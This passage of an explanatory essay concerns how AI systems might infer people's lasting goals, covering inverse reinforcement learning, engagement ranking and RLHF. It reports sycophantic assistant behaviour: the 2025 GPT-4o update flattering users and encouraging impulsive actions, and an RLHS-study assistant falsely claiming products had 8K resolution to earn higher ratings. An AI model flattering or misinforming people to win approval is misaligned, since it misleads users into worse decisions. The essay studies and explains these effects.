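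Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in mazes with five exits, who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method inferred these numbers almost perfectly. It predicted 44 per cent of the simulated people's next moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann observer. That is a weak comparison, since picking one of the four directions at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. The test was also easier because the simulated people planned exactly as the method assumed. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to the rewards it inferred, so it estimated how far people looked ahead much better than what they wanted.

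The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes one of three colours and another tries to pick it out. A speaker who thinks about the listener might call a purple patch "blue" if one of the other colours is a better match for "purple". The budget here is the number of steps of such reasoning a player goes through. In the fitted model, the least successful pairs spoke literally and the better ones sometimes thought about the listener. But this hardly improved predictions of which colour a speaker meant. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the model's predictions were right 84.0 per cent of the time, against 83.9 per cent for a Boltzmann model. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the figure was 82.7 per cent, against 83.3 per cent for a model that treated every description as literal.

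In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The estimated budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, so it is a plausible measure of how much a player thinks. The model predicted about 44.2 per cent of moves, slightly more than the 43.8 per cent for an earlier method that varies how far players trust their first impressions. The researchers assumed that every player wanted to win, so this test doesn't show whether the model can learn people's goals.

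Knowing a person's search budget is useful even if it barely improves predictions, because an assistant that knows someone misses options more than a few steps away has a reason to point those options out. The method is harder to apply to a person's long-run objectives, because the modeler has to supply the search procedure, and nobody knows what procedure people use to choose a career.

### Splitting behaviour into subgoals

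Ines walks down the hallway from her desk to the kettle, then back to her desk. A reward function that gives each place in the house a fixed value can't explain both walks, because the best direction from the hallway would always be the same. An observer using this function would have to treat one walk as a mistake, even though Ines is pursuing one subgoal after another.

In 2012, Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this problem by dividing the record into groups of actions, each with its own subgoal. A subgoal is a single place with a positive reward, and every other place gets nothing. Their inputs are a map, the likely effect of each action, and a list of places with the action the person took in each. The method then works as follows:

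1. For every place the person visited, calculate the best way to reach it from anywhere on the map.
2. Put all the actions in one group and give the group a subgoal at random.
3. Choose each group's subgoal again, favouring places that make its actions likely.
4. Choose a group for each action again, favouring groups that are large and whose subgoals make the action likely, with a small chance of starting a new group.
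5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and report the subgoals and groups that come up most often.

Suppose eight of Ines's other actions are in a "kettle" group and two are in a "desk" group, and a new group is weighted as if it had one member. She takes a step towards her desk. The probability of that step is 0.1 if she is heading for the kettle, 0.8 if she is heading for the desk and 0.25 for an unknown subgoal. Multiplying each group's weight by the matching probability gives scores of 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The step therefore joins the desk group with probability 1.6/2.65, or about 60 per cent. Favouring large groups stops the observer from inventing a new subgoal for every action.

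Michini and How tested this on a simulated grid of 400 squares. In one test, the simulated person visited four subgoals in a loop and ended where they started. The method found all four, while three standard methods that fit a single reward function never produced a good explanation. When the data came from a single reward function, the new method did about as well as the others. The simulated people always took the best route to each subgoal, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work for people who plan badly.

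To save computing time, the method considers only places the person visited as possible goals. If the walker's record ends at the left door, the method can correctly infer that he was heading for the door. It avoids the whole-route observer's false conclusion because it doesn't infer any goal beyond the door.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) points out that the method also ignores the order of the actions. One mistaken step can therefore look like a change of aim. The method predicts what someone will do in a new place only from how common each subgoal was. If 60 per cent of Ines's recorded actions were steps towards the kettle, it would give a 60 per cent chance that she was heading there, wherever she was in the house.

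Šošić and colleagues changed the method so that actions close together in space or time tend to share a subgoal. Their version can also allow subgoals that the person never reached. If two paths point towards the same distant place, or someone leaves a path and later returns to it, the simplest explanation may be a goal that the recorded paths don't reach. This brings the method closer to recovering a larger goal, as long as the goal is on the map and people head roughly towards it. These conditions don't both hold for someone in fog who deliberately aims to one side of their destination, or for a student whose way to a nursing job leads through a library.

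### Order, memory and changes of aim

Robotics researchers look for subgoals because success often comes too late to guide learning. In *HIRL* (2016), Krishnan, Garg and colleagues give the example of a surgeon closing a wound. The final goal is a small scar, but a robot can learn more easily from whether each stitch is even.

Their method takes several demonstrations of the same task and looks for moments when the pattern of movement changes. If the change comes at a similar point in different demonstrations, that point becomes a subgoal. The method then records which subgoals the robot has reached, and infers a separate reward for each stage. Without this record, a robot could collect a reward for the second stage before completing the first. In a simulated parking task, the car has to pull up beside the space and then reverse into it. A program that learnt from these staged rewards reached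 an 80 per cent success rate in 32 per cent fewer steps than one that learnt from rewards inferred by a standard method.

Krishnan and colleagues assume that the demonstrations succeed and that a signal for overall success is already available. Their method finds the subgoals, such as individual stitches, but the engineers already know what outcome they want for the scar. The method also needs to see the same task several times. People park often enough for that, but Ines will probably choose a career only once or twice.

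A reward machine is a more general way of recording progress. It consists of a few stages and rules for moving between them, so it can, for example, reward delivering coffee only after someone has made it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers reward machines from behaviour, without data on when the person receives a reward. A reward machine comes closer to the larger goal than a list of places does because it includes how the subgoals fit together into a task, but it still leaves out the reason for doing the task.

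Newer methods try to work out when a person or an animal switches from one aim to another. One earlier version assumed that the chance of switching depends only on the current aim, which poorly describes thirst or tiredness because they build up over time. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to estimate how likely each aim is at every step, based on what has happened so far. The researchers choose the number of aims, and the method infers a reward function for each.

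The method alternates between two calculations. First it multiplies the network's estimate of how likely each aim is by the probability of the latest action given that aim. Suppose the network gives a mouse a 70 per cent chance of looking for water and a 30 per cent chance of going home, and the mouse turns left, which has a probability of 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Multiplying gives scores of 0.14 and 0.27, so going home is now the more likely aim, at 66 per cent. The method then uses these probabilities to improve both the network and the reward functions, and repeats the process. It needs the whole record before it starts, so it can't help anyone while they are still acting.

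Sheng and colleagues applied this to ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Water was available in one of them, at most once every 90 seconds. With three aims, the method produced one reward function that led to the water, one that led home and one with no clear destination, which the researchers called exploration. On records it hadn't seen, it gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of about 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the best earlier method in the comparison. More aims would have fitted the data a little better, so three was partly the researchers' choice. Knowing that the mice were thirsty made the result much easier to interpret.

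The same method divided recordings of people operating robot arms into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. These stages are sensible, but they would look much the same whether a person was clearing a table or setting it. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns each complete record, rather than each stage, to one of several reward functions, and the number of functions need not be known in advance. A reward function can stand for a person's strategy as well as their aim, so two students who both wanted to pass, one by memorising and one by understanding, might appear to want different things.

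The methods differ in what they recover and in what someone has to give them first.

| Method | What it needs besides behaviour | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Map, planner and list of final goals | The larger goal, if it is on the list |
| Jacob and colleagues | Search procedure and form of the rewards | Search budget, and goals within the task |
| Michini and How | Map | Subgoals the person reached |
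| Šošić and colleagues | Map | Subgoals, including some not yet reached |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Several successful attempts and a signal of success | Subgoals in order |
| Topper and colleagues | Map of the task | How the stages of a task fit together |
| Sheng and colleagues | Map and number of aims | The current aim and when it changes |

### From subgoals to the aim behind them

An observer can learn more from a series of subgoals than from any one of them. Suppose the observer wants to know whether Ines wants to be a nurse or is only keeping a promise to her mother that she would pass anatomy. Passing the exam fits both. Over the next year, she volunteers at a care home and asks about hospital placements. If someone who wants to be a nurse is three times as likely to volunteer, and six times as likely to ask about placements, as someone who is only keeping a promise, the odds that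 Ines wants to be a nurse rise from even to 18 to 1, or about 95 per cent.

To do this, the observer must treat each subgoal as evidence and know how likely people with different aims are to adopt it. It also has to notice when two subgoals have the same cause. If a friend talked Ines into both the care home and the placement, the second adds little evidence to the first, and odds of 18 to 1 are much too high. Research on planning offers some help, since people tend to choose subgoals that make many later journeys easier. But the most popular subgoals, such as passing exams and saving money, are therefore useful for many aims and are weak evidence of which one a person has.

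Language models could supply some of what these methods lack. A model can suggest aims that nobody listed, because its training texts describe many people who volunteered at care homes and why they did so. It can also use what a person says in conversation or does on a screen, without needing a map. But its guesses start from what is common, so it might miss a student who is studying anatomy to draw better. Asking it to explain its answer is not a reliable check, because the reasoning it writes down may not be what produced the answer, as *Extracting Search Trees* found in games.

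A fair test would need people whose aims the researchers knew from another source. They could ask first-year students about their long-run plans, withhold the answers from the model, and give it a month of each student's messages or screen activity. They should also give a second copy of the model only each student's age and course. If 70 per cent of the class want to be nurses, a model that always answers "nurse" will be right for 70 per cent of them without learning anything from their behaviour.

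## Clicks, ratings and short comparisons as evidence of lasting interests

Developers usually train a video feed or an AI assistant on brief signals that each record a different moment, such as a click, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. They don't usually give it a list of life goals to choose between.

| Signal | When the person gives it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Before seeing the content | What looked worth opening |
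| Time spent watching | While seeing it | What held their attention |
| Thumbs-up or star rating | Just after an answer | How good the answer seemed |
| Choice between two answers | Just after reading both | Which answer seemed better |
| Survey answer | When asked | What they say they want |
| Returning a purchase | After using it | Whether it suited them |

Only the last signal reliably comes after the consequences, and it is rare. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). A company that ranks content this way assumes people engage with what they want to see.

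Suppose Ines, the student with the anatomy exam, watches videos until one in the morning. The company's log would look the same under four different explanations. She may be pursuing a subgoal, such as finding a clear explanation of the heart valves. She may be acting on impulse and wish she could stop. She may not know that the next video will be no better than the last. Or her preferences may have changed after weeks of watching, so that she now likes the videos more than the evenings she used to spend with friends.

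### One user with two processes

A party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps may want the host to refill it or to take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model of online platforms. They assume that the platform's only aim is to benefit its users, but that it can observe only how long they stay.

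In the model, a user looks at one item after another. An impulsive process reacts first and, with probability p, carries the user straight on to the next item. Otherwise a reflective process decides whether to stay. The reflective process gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants another with probability q. Every item also costs W, which is what the user could have gained by doing something else. On average,

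session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the extra items the user consumes on impulse after having had enough, each of which brings no value and still subtracts W. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

Let W be 1. The table shows what happens when a platform changes its content in different ways.

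| Content | p | Items wanted | Value per item | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 0.5 | 5 | 2.4 | 6 | 6 |

If sessions lengthen from five items to eight, the platform can't tell from their length whether the benefit has risen to 8 or fallen to 2. The last row shows that moreish content, which is hard to put down, may also be worth more to the user.

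If the platform keeps making the original content more moreish, sessions reach ten items when p is about 0.83, and the user's net benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point, a user who can foresee how the visit will go stops opening the app, and session length drops from ten items to zero. The platform would have seen only steady improvement until the user quit.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can estimate what a visit will be worth. Someone who underestimates their own impulsiveness might not quit. With p at 0.9, they would look at 14 items per visit and lose 4 each time.

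The model explains how impulse could mislead a platform, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also assumes that the reflective process represents what the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind can't be inferred from behaviour. Long sessions can also mislead a platform when no impulse is involved. If Ines watches twelve videos because the first eleven explain the heart valves badly, her session is longer because the content is worse.

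### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking program would have shown each person, and covered the page so they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together, and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

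Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when a program ranked their tweets than when tweets appeared in order of time. But participants said they wanted the program's tweets only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones by 0.18 standard deviations, which is also a small difference. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the program's selection would be rated higher than a random one from the latest tweets about 45 times in 100. The differences in emotion were larger. The program's political tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger and made readers 0.37 standard deviations angrier.

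Impulse could explain this, because people may stop to read something that makes them angry even if they would rather not see it. But the audit compared two sets of tweets and did not measure how long each participant would have lingered over each one, so it can't show that the same person was drawn to a tweet and rejected it. Some people may read hostile tweets for a purpose, such as finding out what their opponents are saying, without wanting more of them. Others couldn't have known that a tweet would annoy them until they read it. A one-time survey can't show whether anyone's preferences had changed, although Milli and colleagues note that ranking can gradually influence whom people follow.

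The researchers then re-ranked each person's tweets, about twenty in all, by whether the person had said they wanted more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the program's selection, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a more pleasant feed that also confirms what they already believe.

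The re-ranking drew on only twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it is a weak test of what a whole platform could do with such answers. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. A stated preference is more reflective than a click, but these participants gave theirs right after reading each tweet, and they may have felt differently about their time on Twitter a year later.

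### Choosing between two answers

Developers of AI assistants often use comparisons instead of clicks. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks one. A program called a reward model learns to give the chosen answers higher scores, using the Boltzmann formula for two options:

P(A chosen) = 1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

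The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies now also train on material generated from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central part. It also points out that most of these comparisons capture short-term preferences.

What the scores mean depends on how people compare two short pieces of behaviour. The standard assumption is that they add up the rewards within each piece, which researchers call its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far each piece departs from the best course. They call this departure regret, though it is a calculation and not a feeling. When actions have certain results,

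regret = best total available at the start − (rewards in the piece + best total available at the end)

One example compares two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and drives towards the wall, and the clip stops just before a serious crash. In the second, the car starts out heading for the wall and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a scrape and 100 for a crash.

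| Clip | Best total at the start | Rewards in the clip | Best total at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives towards the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The first clip has the higher partial return, because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has the lower regret, and most people would probably prefer it. Similarly, memorising old questions for her exam takes Ines fewer evenings this term than learning how the heart works, so it has the better partial return. But by the end of next year it will have taken her three more evenings in total, so it has a regret of 3 and learning has none.

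To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery, then had them compare pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The regret model gave people's choices a typical probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for guessing. With plenty of data, both models led to nearly the best possible driving, but with little data the regret model did so more often.

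This advantage is modest, and it comes from a game whose rules and payoffs the researchers had explained. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best course when they see it. A career adviser and an 18-year-old comparing two answers about which subjects to study might both judge by regret and still disagree, because only the adviser knows what the subjects lead to. Such a comparison can reflect long-run consequences only as well as the person making it can foresee them.

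Partial return causes further problems. Suppose each move of the van has a reward of -1, but a program mistakenly learns a reward of +1. This adds 2 to every move, so two routes of equal length still differ by the same amount, and comparing them can't reveal the error. But a van rewarded for every move does best by never arriving. With language models, a whole answer usually counts as one step. If people judge that step only by the reward it contains, their choices will be the same however much weight they give to the future, so even unlimited comparisons couldn't reveal that weight.

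According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the two accounts agree when both pieces have the same starting point, their results are certain, and nothing follows them. A request to translate a menu comes close to this because the matter ends with the answer. When someone asks whether to leave their job, most of what is important comes afterwards. The training method doesn't reveal which account is right, since the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

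### The update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and started to roll it back on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as noticeably more sycophantic than the previous version. It flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

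OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Users' ratings can be a useful extra training signal, but a small change in their weight can change whether training favours honest or flattering answers. Suppose an honest answer scores 3 on the main signal and 1 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 2 and 3. If the ratings count 0.4 times as much as the main signal, the honest answer scores higher overall, 3.4 to 3.2. If they count 0.6 times as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 3.8 to 3.6.

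The update had looked good in most of OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who had spent longer with it, felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. It launched the update because of the users' response and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But it published no figures on how ratings affected the model, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The GPT‑4o update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

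A thumbs-up doesn't show why a user liked a response. Someone whose essay the assistant calls brilliant may enjoy the praise while knowing that it means little. Someone else may believe it and hand the essay in unchanged. Their thumbs-up comes from ignorance, because they wanted a good mark and thought the assistant was helping them get one. A third person may have asked for encouragement to finish a first draft, in which case the praise served their subgoal.

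### Rating the advice after seeing what it led to

If people give poor feedback because they can't foresee the consequences, it may help to show them the consequences first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tested a way to do this without waiting for real outcomes. After a conversation with an assistant, the user makes a decision, and a language model simulates what happens next. The user, or a program standing in for the user, rates the assistant only after seeing the simulated outcome.

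Even an imperfect simulation can remove a reason for an assistant to mislead people. When people rate an assistant immediately, it can get a better rating by making them too optimistic. If the outcome comes from a simulation that leaves out what the assistant said, false promises can't improve it.

In the main test, the assistant helped customers to choose between three products whose features they couldn't see. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. The researchers scored each decision as follows:

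- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

The researchers trained some assistants on immediate ratings and others on ratings given after a simulated outcome. As training on immediate ratings continued, those ratings rose while the real value of the decisions fell. In one case, an assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none had it.

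Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try the trained assistants. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learnt whether it met their requirement and could return it. Everyone gave a second rating.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
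| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost identical first ratings, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no detectable correlation with the value of the decision.

This is clear evidence that the participants' first ratings reflected ignorance. Their requirement stayed the same throughout, and they changed their ratings because they learnt a fact. The experiment gave them no subgoal that conflicted with a larger aim, and their preferences had no time to change. A language model acting as the customer provided the feedback used in training, so the participants only tested the result of that training.

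Hindsight was also unusually easy to provide here, because one fact determined whether the purchase was good. Liang and colleagues recognise that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with many stages. Rating advice about Ines's career this way would require simulating her working life, including how much she would enjoy it.

An easier method is to ask people to imagine the consequences. The raters in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) ranked answers after imagining that someone had followed the advice consistently for several months. This may prompt raters to think about whether a person could keep to the advice. But the method relies on the raters' own foresight, so it won't help much with consequences they don't know about.

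### What people think after weeks of use

More recent studies follow people for longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day for three weeks. The assistant agreed with people in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged people in the third. The fourth group had no assistant.

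In each session, people who talked to the agreeable assistant felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful and were in a better mood afterwards than people who talked to the neutral one. Over the three weeks, though, they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social life, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people.

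This looks more like a change in preferences, or at least in standards, than like ignorance. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the agreeable group. The agreeable assistant may have become a reference point that made ordinary conversations seem worse, much as a taxi driver who has a good morning may expect more from the afternoon. A statistical analysis supported this explanation, but the researchers did not vary people's standards directly. The effect was also small, and lower satisfaction does not necessarily mean regret.

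In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with an agreeable assistant and another with a challenging one, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. So people's choice of assistant doesn't show which one they think gives better advice, because many choose the one they enjoy talking to.

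Two studies from 2025 found similar contrasts between an assistant's immediate appeal and its later effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted an agreeable assistant more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair a conflict with someone, by 28 per cent after reading its response to an imagined conflict and by 10 per cent after a live conversation. They may have been less aware of the other person's point of view, because the agreeable assistant was less likely to mention it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared assistants that sought a relationship with the user and assistants that avoided one. Those that sought one improved people's mood by 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit shrank over repeated sessions,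 and they did not improve people's longer-term wellbeing.

Sharma and colleagues looked for such effects in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. They searched for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

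Some people asked the assistant to write every message in a romantic exchange, and apparently sent the messages as written. A few users later regretted sending messages it had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". For them, the subgoal of getting a good reply tonight could have worked against the larger aim of finding a partner who likes them as they are. But the researchers could usually see only single conversations, so they couldn't measure how often people regretted the messages. They also note that the high ratings may reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

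High ratings don't always mean that advice changes what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a real donation after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three conditions. By contrast, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

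None of these studies asked people to rate advice about an important decision and then asked the same people about it again months later. Such a study could also help to distinguish between the possible reasons for any difference in the ratings. If the people who changed their minds had learnt something new, giving others that information at the start should change their first rating. If they had acted on impulse, making others wait a day before rating should have a similar effect. Asking people what they wanted the advice for would help to reveal a subgoal. To detect changed preferences, the researchers would need to compare these people with a group who had not used the assistant.

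### Why the choice of the moment still counts

In many cases, clicks and ratings reflect a user's lasting interests well enough. Someone who asks how to convert miles into kilometres, for example, can tell almost at once whether the answer helped. OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something went wrong, and user feedback was among the signals that led it to withdraw the sycophantic update within days. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, if impulse plays no part, a user who stays longer because the content remains interesting also benefits more. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

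Choices also have an advantage over statements. Ines can say that she wants to watch less television without giving anything up. If she watches a series instead of seeing a friend, she gives up time with that friend, so her choice may be a better guide to what she enjoys than her description of herself.

Later judgements can be wrong too. Knox and colleagues use the example of a lottery ticket, which is usually a bad purchase even if it happens to win. Someone who rates her decision after winning will probably approve of it. Averaging ratings over many simulated outcomes would remove most of the effect of luck, but a real person sees only one outcome. And if her preferences have changed since then, her later rating shows what she wants now, which may not be what she wanted when she made the choice.

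These are good reasons to take momentary choices seriously, but they become weaker once a company uses those choices to select what people see. Suppose each item's rating is the sum of its lasting benefit and its momentary appeal. Suppose also that both follow bell curves, and that the standard deviation of appeal is three times that of benefit. If benefit and appeal are unrelated, an item rated 10 points above average will be about 1 point above average in benefit. Selecting the highest-rated items would then help people, though inefficiently. But if more appealing items tend to be less beneficial, with a correlation of −0.5, the same item will be about 0.7 points below average in benefit, and selecting by ratings would make people worse off.

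Flattery could earn high ratings and still work against someone's long-run aims if it replaces criticism they need. A funny explanation of the heart valves might not do this harm, because a student can enjoy it and learn from it. A company can't tell these cases apart by collecting more ratings, but it could ask a random sample of users how things turned out and check whether the items with the highest ratings had also served them best.

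## Whether there is a long-run objective to find, and what a helper should do if unsure

A helper can learn only a little from clicks, ratings and answers about what Ines, the student with the anatomy exam, wants from her life. The helper may still assume that she wants something definite and that better evidence would reveal it. Russell's argument rests on this assumption, because he treats near-term behaviour as indirect evidence of deeper, long-term preferences. If Ines has no such preferences, a helper that claims to serve them is acting on its own guess about what she wants.

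### Two films of a life

Russell defends the assumption with a thought experiment about choosing between films of two possible future lives. In one film, Ines might work as a nurse on a children's ward and live near her mother. In the other, she might drop out after failing physiology and spend thirty years in a job she dislikes.

The films remove the usual sources of error. Ines doesn't have to plan, because she sees all the consequences, and no immediate reward tempts her. If she would choose the ward, but memorising old exam questions is leading her towards the other life, then memorising is a mistake by her own standards, even if she has never compared the two lives.

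Nobody can show her these films, but for Russell the choice she would make is still a fact about her now, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet. On this view, Ines only needs to be someone who would respond in a definite way, even if she has no ranking of lives stored in her head.

But sugar dissolves however you drop it into the water, whereas Ines's choice might depend on which film came first, or on whether she had to pick a life or reject one. If it did, we would have no obvious reason to call one of her answers her real preference. Watching forty years of herself as a nurse might also make her care more about nursing than she did before. A short film would change her less, but someone would have to decide which scenes to leave out.

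### Answers that depend on the question

Psychologists have used much smaller choices to test whether people's preferences depend on the question they are asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a study that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave gamblers an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average.

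About half the gamblers took each bet when they had to choose between them. But when they had to name the lowest price they would accept for each, 88 per cent put a higher price on the bet with the large prize. So did 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet.

The same thing happens with choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In another experiment, people considered $1,600 in eighteen months and $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose, 74 per cent took the earlier payment, but when asked how much immediate cash each payment was worth to them, 75 per cent put a higher value on the later one. Someone who discounts at a steady rate should prefer the earlier payment only if that rate is above about 13.6 per cent a year. More than half of these people were above that rate by one measure and below it by the other, so an observer estimating their patience would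 get a different answer from each question.

Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money. These reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners. He concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of reporting one they already had. A later book edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic suggests that people sometimes do this with whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. Such preferences may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008; not Herbert Simon) found signs that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and that these preferences don't constrain later decisions.

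Russell could reply that these choices were nearly ties. The two bets had the same average value, so a small shift of attention was enough to reverse a preference. Few people would change their minds about a life of constant pain because someone reworded the question. Preferences can also change between situations because, as the review article *Values and preferences* points out, they depend on goals, and goals depend heavily on context. Ines wants coffee the night before her exam and not the night after, but her long-run aims are the same on both nights.

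Economists also tried hard to make the reversals disappear, and eventually succeeded in experimental markets where people made the choices repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. People may discover their real preferences with this kind of practice. But people penalized for inconsistency also learn to make their answers agree, which doesn't show which of the earlier answers was right. And people can't practice choosing a career this way, with many repetitions and feedback after each one.

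The evidence therefore suggests that people don't have a complete ranking of possible lives that stays the same however they are asked about it. They may still have firm preferences between lives that differ greatly.

### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

When people make inconsistent choices, many economists treat some of those choices as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and perfect self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists have described the shell's faults in detail, but they have no psychological account of the agent inside it.

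Infante and colleagues test the idea with an imagined cafeteria customer, Joe, who chooses cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. They ask whether he would choose the same food wherever it was on the counter.

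He would if there were a correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, since he could work it out. But the theory of rational choice doesn't guarantee that there is one. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he still feels Joe's pull towards the food at the front, and he can follow it without making a reasoning error. So correcting all of Joe's errors may not reveal a hidden preference between cake and fruit.

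An experiment with coffee mugs raises the same difficulty. Students who were given a mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Having just been given a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether the owners' price is too high or the choosers' price is too low.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. A customer who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same electricity has made one, because we can safely assume that she would rather pay less. Ines's revision is a similar case if she only wants to spend as few evenings on it as possible, since nine evenings are better than twelve. Her choice between nursing and music may be more like the choice between cake and fruit.

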